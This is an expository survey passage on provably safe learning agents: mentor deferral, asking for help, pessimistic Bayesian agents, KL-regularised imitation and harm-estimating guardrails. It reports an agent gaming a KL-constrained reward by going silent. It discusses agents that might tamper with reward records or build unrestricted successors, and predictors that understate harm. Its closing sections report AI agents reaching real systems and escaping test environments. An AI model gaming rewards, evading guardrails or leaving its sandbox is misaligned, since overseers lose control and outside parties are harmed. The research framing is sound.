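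Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, $\beta_t$ tends to zero and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both priors contain a finite amount of uncertainty, so Mentee can't keep deferring with more than some fixed probability, because it would then gain infinite information. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own earned less.

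This does not make Mentee safe overall. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The theorem also compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current position, so the guarantee still holds if Mentee is already in a trap. Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy in the same way.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and a trap gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps and collected more reward than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee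 was told the four things a cell could contain and was given a list of possible mentors that included the real one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) adds a safety theorem for a Bayesian agent of this general kind. The agent uses its uncertainty to recognise when pursuing reward is risky and then hands control to a trusted mentor. Its regret relative to the best of its mentors is sublinear. Its own reward-seeking policy also never triggers any low-complexity event (roughly, one with a short description) before a mentor has triggered it. The agent relies on a universal prior, and computable approximations are still future work.

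### The chance of surviving the whole run

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues drop the Bayesian prior, because the calculations are intractable in complex environments, and make avoiding disaster the agent's only goal. At each step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as a camera image or a patient's test results, and chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

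$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Plaut and colleagues require this total to tend to zero as the run gets longer. Sublinear regret would be far too weak, because it only requires the average per step to tend to zero. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each step of a run of $T$ steps. Over 10,000 steps, the risk is 1 per cent per step, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, which is practically zero.

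The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality nobody sees the probability of a disaster, only whether one occurred. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new input, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

In other words, when the agent is in situation $x$, copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as copying what the mentor would do in $x$. If the mentor is optimal, this follows from the Lipschitz condition that SafeMDP and related algorithms use.

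### Why a perfect mentor may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, the worst-case expected regret of any algorithm tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. This means the mentor can be certain to avoid disaster while the agent is almost certain to cause it. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

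The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections and uses a coin toss for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and $L = 1$. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections. It can only guess there, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. A wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing disaster, so the chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

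The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would survive more than 60 per cent of the time. With only 1,000, the agent could ask about every section.

The construction works because the mentor's policy can switch between actions as often as the proof requires. The positive theorem therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*. With two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible assignment of actions matches some policy in the class. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one.

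The inputs must also not be too concentrated in any small region. Otherwise the policies must meet a stricter condition, a finite *Littlestone dimension*, under which the theorem holds even if an adversary chooses each input. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) shows what an adversary can do in a related problem, where a learner incurs a penalty each time it consults an expert. There are two labels, separated by an unknown boundary between 0 and 1. The adversary always picks the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the boundary, so the learner must either consult the expert or guess at even odds. Each error in that problem has a fixed penalty. Local generalization would make the same attack much less harmful, because after 20 questions the next input is within a millionth of inputs that the mentor has already answered, and a wrong guess carries almost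 no risk.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows a learned policy, but it asks for help when an input is too far from earlier ones.

1. It keeps a weight for each of a finite set of policies that approximates the mentor's class, and draws one of them, with the better-performing policies more likely.
2. With a fixed probability $p$, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
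3. It checks the action that the drawn policy proposes. If the mentor has not chosen this action for some recorded input within a distance of $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions, the agent asks and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the action.

Suppose a car's only input is the distance to an obstacle, the familiarity limit is half a metre, and the mentor once chose to continue at 50 metres. The car may continue at 49.8 metres, but at 40 metres it has to ask the mentor. The learning method in the first two steps limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk of each one to $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$.

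For $T$ steps, Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$. Regret is then at most $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the agent asks at most $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The table shows these rates for a million steps, with $L = 1$.

| Input dimensions | Mistakes | Risk per mistake | Added risk of disaster | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
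| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 72% |

The agent must ask many more questions as the number of dimensions grows, because it needs an answer near every input it might meet. If the points are a tenth of a unit apart, covering a line of unit length takes about 10 questions, but covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes about 10 billion. To compensate, the algorithm treats inputs as familiar even when they are much farther from those it has asked about, which makes each mistake more dangerous. In ten dimensions, it would take $10^{42}$ steps to reach the figures in the first row.

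At these settings $p$ is 0.72, so the agent actually asks for help 72 per cent of the time, even if every input is familiar. The constants make the risk figures worse. The logarithm alone multiplies them by about 14, which raises 0.01 to 0.14 and leaves no guarantee in ten dimensions.

### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues ended the 2024 paper by asking whether an agent in an MDP with traps and no resets could also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while requesting help less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, even with infinitely many states.

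The 2025 definition of regret is also stricter than the 2024 one. The 2024 definition applies the mentor's policy to the inputs the agent encounters. The 2025 definition compares the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state and each follows its own path from there. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the agent is in Hell, the difference in reward adds to the agent's regret at every later step.

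The proof converts an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three stages, called reductions. Suppose the ordinary algorithm makes at most one mistake in total if it is given the right answer after every step. Let the run last a million steps, with one input dimension and $L = 1$.

1. *From full feedback to occasional questions.* The agent asks at random on about 32,000 steps and learns only from those. It hears one answer in 32, so its expected number of mistakes rises to at most 32.
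2. *From few mistakes to no disaster.* The agent adds the distance check, with a limit of 0.001. Each mistake then adds a risk of at most 0.001, for a total of about 0.032. The check needs on the order of 1,000 extra questions for each action.
3. *From no disaster to high reward.* The algorithm stays the same. Lost reward is at most about $T$ times the added risk, which is 32,000 out of a possible million.

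An agent can avoid disaster by doing nothing useful, so the last stage needs more than a guarantee against disaster. It uses the fact that this agent never sees the payoffs and so behaves the same way whatever they are. The bound from the second stage therefore applies to every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving into particular states, and the bound then shows that the agent is about as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states. They split the lost reward into a part due to being in worse states and a part due to choosing worse actions there, and bound each part separately.

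Total regret and the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps in $n$ dimensions. For a million steps in one dimension, the agent asks on about 3 per cent of steps and loses about 3 per cent of the attainable reward. In ten dimensions, both figures are 53 per cent. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it need not cover the whole space with questions.

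Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor. But it can handle states that it will never see twice, whereas Kosoy's analysis requires a finite number of states.

### A safe mentor who answers in time

Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with zero regret is as likely to cause a disaster as the mentor is, and even a small risk per step adds up over a long run. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there is no such mentor.

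A mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, though. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, yet might fail to veto one that an agent proposed. An agent that lets the mentor choose what to do can therefore be safer than one that asks permission for its own plans.

In all of these models, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in three seconds, so a backup driver who needs that long to take over may be too late. The mentor must also be available at every step, at least early on, and one person cannot give that much attention to thousands of deployed agents.

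*Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. It already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. Following this policy earns at most 1 but could lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0. The agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar conditions, and only where its data do not show that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, though the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

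If every input is far from familiar conditions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret. At a distance of $T$, acting might earn 1 or lose almost $LT$, and the agent can't learn which by abstaining. The approach also depends on abstaining always being safe.

### A known class of policies

The agents also need some information about how the mentor chooses. Kosoy's agent must have the mentor's true behaviour among its hypotheses, and Mentee must have it in its prior. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need a class of policies that contains the mentor's. They also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, but a surgeon acting as mentor may answer inconsistently when tired.

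Engineers could choose a very broad class to be sure it includes the mentor, but the computation required grows quickly with the class's VC dimension $d$. The 2024 algorithm replaces the class with a finite set of up to $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ policies and keeps a weight for each. For a million steps in one input dimension, that is up to 410,000 policies if $d = 1$ and about $10^{28}$ if $d = 5$.

### Can agents recognise what is unfamiliar?

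Local generalization depends on how the agent measures distance. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. But if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, two very different cases will look alike under a distance based on size alone, and the agent will not ask for help. The algorithms do not need $L$ or the full description of each situation, but they must be able to measure exactly how far an input is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

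Experiments suggest that this is a serious gap. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested agents in CoinRun, a video game in which agents tend to learn a substitute for the real goal of reaching a coin. Asking for help consistently improved the agents' performance. But the methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had made mistakes. The internal state apparently did not represent the coin, so these methods could not detect that a coin was in an unusual place. Asking late can still help in a game, but not after an irreversible mistake.

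*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, of 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. Each agent had mastered a set of training tasks without help. It then faced different tasks, in which it could ask a simulated expert for help but was penalized for doing so. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. In ten environments, simple scores based on the agent's confidence in its own action clearly outperformed a neural network trained to detect unfamiliar inputs.

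A policy trained directly on the test tasks, with access to the expert, did substantially better than the ordinary methods in ten environments. This suggests that the information needed to judge when to ask for help was often available, but the ordinary methods failed to use it.

These results are evidence that current detectors do not meet the theorems' assumption that the agent measures distance correctly. They do not contradict the theorems themselves. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Danesh and colleagues tested only one type of detector and measured reward in tasks that restart after each attempt.

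Training may help agents learn when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when to ask a person, and attributes their failures to a lack of training rather than an inability to learn. Ordinary training rewards an agent for completing tasks or pleasing people, but does not penalise it for confidently solving the wrong problem. Agents that were also rewarded for noticing ambiguity and asking well-targeted questions asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task. No theorem covers an agent trained this way, so only testing can show how often it fails to ask.

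## Can an agent avoid harms that nobody has specified?

Shields, cost functions and unsafe sets cover only listed harms, and in a complicated environment the list will be incomplete. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that is wary of anything that has never happened before. Most new events are harmless, but disasters that nobody thought to list are often ones that have not happened yet.

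### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent is Bayesian, like Mentee, and starts with a countable set of world-models that includes the true environment. At each step it ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu,$$

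where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's value in the worst of these models is its pessimistic value.

Suppose a delivery robot has four world-models, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Its usual route is worth 0.6 in all of them. A shortcut is worth 0.9 in the two most probable models and 0 in the others. An ordinary Bayesian agent would take the shortcut because its expected value is 0.765. With $\beta = 0.9$, the robot keeps three models, so the shortcut has a pessimistic value of 0 and the robot stays on its usual route. With $\beta = 0.8$, it keeps only two models and takes the shortcut.

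An agent this cautious explores very little, so it leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step it samples one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's policy according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, which ensures that the second condition holds only finitely often.

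Their performance theorem matches Mentee's. The agent defers less and less often and eventually does at least as well as its mentor would from the same position, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

An event $E$ can be anything that depends on the history and the latest action, such as "the robot has just driven onto a frozen canal". It may be a harm that people would notice only much later. The theorem requires that some program could decide whether $E$ has just happened, within limits on time and memory that the designers set for the world-models. Nobody has to write this program or even think of $E$. Then

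$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a positive number that is usually smaller for more complicated events.

The proof compares $\mu$ with a more alarming twin.

1. Let $\mu_E$ be a world-model that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's set contains every world-model within the designers' limits, so it contains $\mu_E$. The prior probability of $\mu_E$ is $c_E$ times that of $\mu$.
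2. Until $E$ happens, both models make the same predictions. No observation can favour either of them, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$.
3. The probability of the true model rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to $1/k$ of its initial value is at most $1/k$. If it were higher, a gambler could make an average profit from fair bets.
4. The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability below $1-\beta$. The agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ as long as the probability of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$.
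5. While the agent keeps $\mu_E$, any policy that would cause $E$ at once has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses a better policy, or defers to the mentor if there is none.

The agent can therefore be the first to cause $E$ only if the probability of $\mu$ falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below. The third step implies that the chance of this is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$.

The agent doesn't have to guess which event matters, because its set contains a twin for every event within the limits. A single bound also covers many events. If the probability of $\mu$ stays above $(1-\beta)/c$, the agent respects the precedent for every event with $c_E \geq c$.

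### How much pessimism the bound requires

Suppose $w(\mu) = 10^{-6}$ and $c_E = 10^{-3}$. To keep the failure probability at or below 1 per cent, $1-\beta$ must be at most

$$0.01 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-11}.$$

The agent has to keep models covering at least 99.999999999 per cent of its belief, and any one of them can rule out a plan.

Even these numbers are optimistic. If a model's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program, a prior of $10^{-6}$ corresponds to a program of only about 20 bits. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-306}$. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with its updated beliefs as its prior. If $\mu$ has a probability of 0.5 by then, $1-\beta = 5 \times 10^{-6}$ is enough. But the designers don't know $\mu$, so they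 can't calculate its probability and have to guess how high to set $\beta$.

The proof also fails if the true environment is not among the models. Designers can reduce this risk by including a vast range of programs, but this makes the agent's calculations intractable. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a related approach for agents whose models may all be wrong. Its hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent maximises the value it is guaranteed in the worst case that a hypothesis allows. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to fit the real world, but it guarantees the agent less value.

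### Harmless novelty and familiar harm

The twin models for "the robot has entered a new street" and for the frozen canal both predict disaster, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot defers to its mentor in both cases. It may even defer at the first step of a new year, because any action then completes an event that has never happened before.

Once $E$ has happened and rewards have continued, the data rule out $\mu_E$, and the theorem no longer restricts the agent from causing $E$ again. If the mentor has scraped a parked car once, for example, the theorem doesn't rule out the robot scraping cars every day. The theorem also allows the mentor to cause $E$ first, so it protects people only from events that the mentor avoids.

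A pessimistic agent can also behave differently from its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any value of $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half by a lasting margin. This increases the reward, but an observer testing for a slight bias will eventually be 99 per cent certain that the choices do not come from a fair coin. The observer would probably never become that certain if the mentor made every choice.

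It is itself an unprecedented event when the observer becomes certain. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, the agent will probably not make the final choice that causes this event, so the mentor would have to make it. The agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still create a situation in which the mentor's ordinary behaviour has an unprecedented result.

### A simpler form of pessimism

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* obtains a similar result without a search for the worst model. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. Whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. This keeps the agent's own policy from causing $E$ before a mentor does, as long as

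$$L \geq 2^{K(E) + C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $E$.

Unlike the 2020 bound, this one has no failure probability and does not depend on $w(\mu)$. The prior probability of the true environment instead affects how often the agent has to defer for safety. The expected number of times is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

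For a 10-bit event, $L$ must be at least 1,024 even if $C$ is zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w(\mu) = 10^{-6}$, the limit is then about 1.4 million deferrals.

A larger $L$ also gives some protection against harms that have happened a few times before. If $L$ is 100 times the minimum for an event, the agent leaves at least the first nine occurrences of that event to mentors. However, the agent still avoids new events whether they are good or bad, so it can't achieve anything simple to describe that none of its mentors could achieve. It might also build a successor that lacks the restriction, and a mentor who then took over from the agent might be unable to stop the successor.

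### Why imitating people is a weak constraint

An agent that never did anything its mentor would never do would avoid many unlisted harms. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent has this property with a probability that tends to 1 as $\beta$ does, if a program within the limits can check which actions the mentor rules out. Developers of language models have a more practical method with a similar aim. They first train a model to imitate human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning while penalising departures from the imitator. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

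$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $b$ is the imitator, or base policy. If $b$ gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, always taking it costs 6.9 units, called nats. If $b$ gives it a probability of zero, the cost is infinite.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the base policy only predicts what people would do. Suppose people never take action $x$, but the base policy gives it a probability of 1 per cent because it has too little data to rule $x$ out. By ordinary standards, it is still an excellent imitator. But an agent can take $x$ 1 per cent of the time with zero divergence from the base policy, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

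New situations make the problem much worse. For each hypothesis about how people behave, an open-minded Bayesian imitator also considers a second one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. A reward-maximiser can use those later predictions as permission to behave that way. The pessimistic agent's proof uses the same construction, but a pessimist treats the alarming hypothesis as a reason to hold back.

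If describing the event and the behaviour that follows takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the twins keep about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief. The agent can then switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy for a one-off penalty of about $\Delta$ bits, no matter how long it acts afterwards. For $\Delta = 30$, the penalty is about 21 nats. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

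They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies, which Mixtral wrote, sounded positive. The agent could depart from Mixtral's own version of the teacher by up to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, it still used most of the permitted departure to move towards silence.

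A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always behave in a way that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent throughout even one in 22,000 real conversations. Another language model judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons. Silence was at least as frequent when the conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, so a small average budget per word is not reassuring.

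Mixtral is not the theorem's ideal imitator, and the teacher's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simple, inhuman behaviour incurs little penalty under this constraint, but it doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies tend to be simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. Its probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and it uses the remainder as its probability of asking for help. With high probability, the true model stays among the plausible ones, so the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. Limiting how far an agent diverges from this imitator is then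 at least as strict as limiting how far it diverges from the demonstrator. But nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator, and the agent can't use strategies that no demonstrator would try.

### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

A pessimistic model can also check the actions of a separate agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before each action. The guardrail keeps a set of plausible theories, $I^\alpha$. A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every proposed action,

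$$\mathbb{P}(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \leq \max_{i \in I^\alpha} \mathbb{P}(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

Suppose three theories were equally likely at first, and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\alpha$ must be below about 0.017, so 0.01 is suitable. The theories now have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and under them the risk of an action is 0.1, 1 and 60 per cent respectively. The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is about 3 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the action if it used the average. The cautious guardrail uses the bound, which is 60 per cent, so it blocks the action.

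This method needs more information about harm than the pessimistic agent does. Nobody has to write down a safety constraint, but each theory must predict harm, and developers need data about it. That data may be corrupt. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theories, so with a small enough $\alpha$ the guardrail will probably keep both. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Cohen and Hutter make a similar, informal argument that their agent would not seize control of the keyboard people use to enter its rewards.

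Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chose one of ten actions at each of up to 25 steps, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let many explosions happen when it allowed a risk of up to 10 per cent per action, because 25 actions with that risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

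The experiment shows how hard it is to choose $\alpha$. The theorem limits how often the guardrail underestimates a risk but not how far it overestimates one, and Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

### Guardrails with imperfect predictors

All these theorems assume exact Bayesian calculations, which a real system would have to replace with a trained predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that models trained in the usual way are sometimes overconfident. An agent that plans with such a model can find "false treasures", rewards that exist only in the model.

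A predictor can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in rare situations. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) calculates how such errors would affect decisions to defer. If a history has a probability of one in a million in training, the best general upper bound on the predictor's error after that history, measured by KL divergence, is a million times the bound for training as a whole.

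The large $L$ of the Golden Handcuffs agent magnifies errors too. If the predicted probabilities are off by at most $b$, the estimated value can be off by as much as $(L+1)b$. With $L = 1{,}024$ and $b = 0.001$, this error is slightly more than 1, so a true value of −1.5 could be estimated as −0.5, and the agent would not defer when it should. Suwandi shows that raising the threshold by $(L+1)b$ makes the agent defer whenever the ideal agent would, though it may also defer unnecessarily.

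A trained agent that defers exactly when an ideal agent does may still be less safe in some environments. In Suwandi's example, one action is safe in the first of two environments and fails in the second, and another action is safe only in the second. The environments are equally likely, so the ideal agent is indifferent between the actions, but a tiny prediction error can make the trained agent prefer the one the ideal agent doesn't take. Neither agent defers, and in one of the environments the trained agent always fails while the ideal agent never does.

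A predictor might also understate harm as part of a strategy that its designers never intended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training process that never rewards predictions for their effects on the world. Before the system releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of harm compared with staying silent, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The main theorem is that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous despite this guardrail. It assumes that training does not favour such predictors and that they are rare, because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

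This theorem measures danger by what an ideal Bayesian would expect from the available data, not by what is true. It does not cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An answer can therefore pass the guardrail and still cause a harm that nothing in the data suggested.

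## Why can a system with a safety proof still cause harm?

An unforeseen harm of this kind does not disprove the guardrail's theorem, which holds only under its assumptions. A system with a correct proof can still cause harm because:

- the environment breaks an assumption;
- the property does not cover the harm;
- the running software differs from the algorithm in the theorem;
- the permitted failure probability is too large for the number of runs.

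For example, a guessed smoothness constant can violate an assumption of the proof, and replacing a Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks changes the algorithm the proof covers. Such failures are better documented in ordinary software, because researchers have searched verified programs for bugs.

### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data, and a machine-checked proof establishes that users get consistent answers. These systems do not learn, but their proofs depend on assumptions, as a learning agent's would. The study found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disks, three were in the verification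 tools, and two were in the specifications.

Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Suppose one user stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads the request and stores "Reply" under another name. If the network delivers the "NA" message again, the server reapplies it and overwrites the request. A third user then sees the reply but not the request that prompted it, an outcome the proof rules out only for a reliable network.

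IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, which many users would expect. If the network duplicates a client's request to add 1 to a counter, a server that adds 2 still satisfies the specification. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the omission, because the proof is correct.

Verdi's proof covered how servers agree on the order of requests, but not the code that reads requests from the network. That code assumed a single read always returns a whole request. When a request arrived in pieces, the server tried to interpret the first piece and crashed. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into an ordinary request, after which the server returned wrong values for other entries.

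*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes the same gap in production systems. The formal specification of Raft, the agreement method that Verdi implements, covers only the core protocol. Programmers have to turn this into working code and add the rest themselves, and the result is only as reliable as the assumptions they make.

### Small risks over many runs

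In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it had tested the hacking abilities of its Claude models. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained access to real computer systems (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Nobody had proved a limit on this risk, and a useful limit would have to be very strict. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A theorem that capped the risk at 1 in 20,000 per run would have allowed an average of seven such runs, so these six would not have contradicted it. If the runs were independent, keeping the chance of even one incident across all 141,006 runs below 1 per cent would require a cap of about 1 in 14 million per run. Testing could hardly confirm that cap, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 42 million runs without an incident.

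The real runs were probably not independent, because four of the six affected the same organisation. A fault in the set-up can cause failures in many runs at once, and a failure probability calculated for a sound set-up does not apply to those runs.

### Can the agent make its mistakes in a simulator?

An agent that trains in a simulator makes its mistakes there, but a safety proof about the simulator applies to the real world only as far as the two match. Small differences matter because they accumulate. If the simulator and the real world produce the same next state 99.9 per cent of the time at each step, they agree throughout a run of 1,000 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. A policy that never crashes in the simulator could therefore crash in up to 63 per cent of real runs.

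That is the worst case, and many differences do no harm. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, well enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the approximation has no proven error limit, so a safety proof could not rely on it. In their 2021 review, Brunke and colleagues called the transfer from simulation to real systems a research area in itself.

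Some AI agents write and run software, so they practice on real computers. Engineers have little physics to simulate, but the agent's mistakes are harmless only if it cannot reach anything outside the practice environment. Any safety argument therefore depends on the assumption that the environment is sealed.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which this assumption failed.

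| Disclosure | Stage | Why the environment was not sealed | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | A flaw nobody knew about | Hugging Face, an AI platform |
| Anthropic, July | Evaluation | A configuration error | Systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Training | A gap in the restrictions | An outside chatbot |

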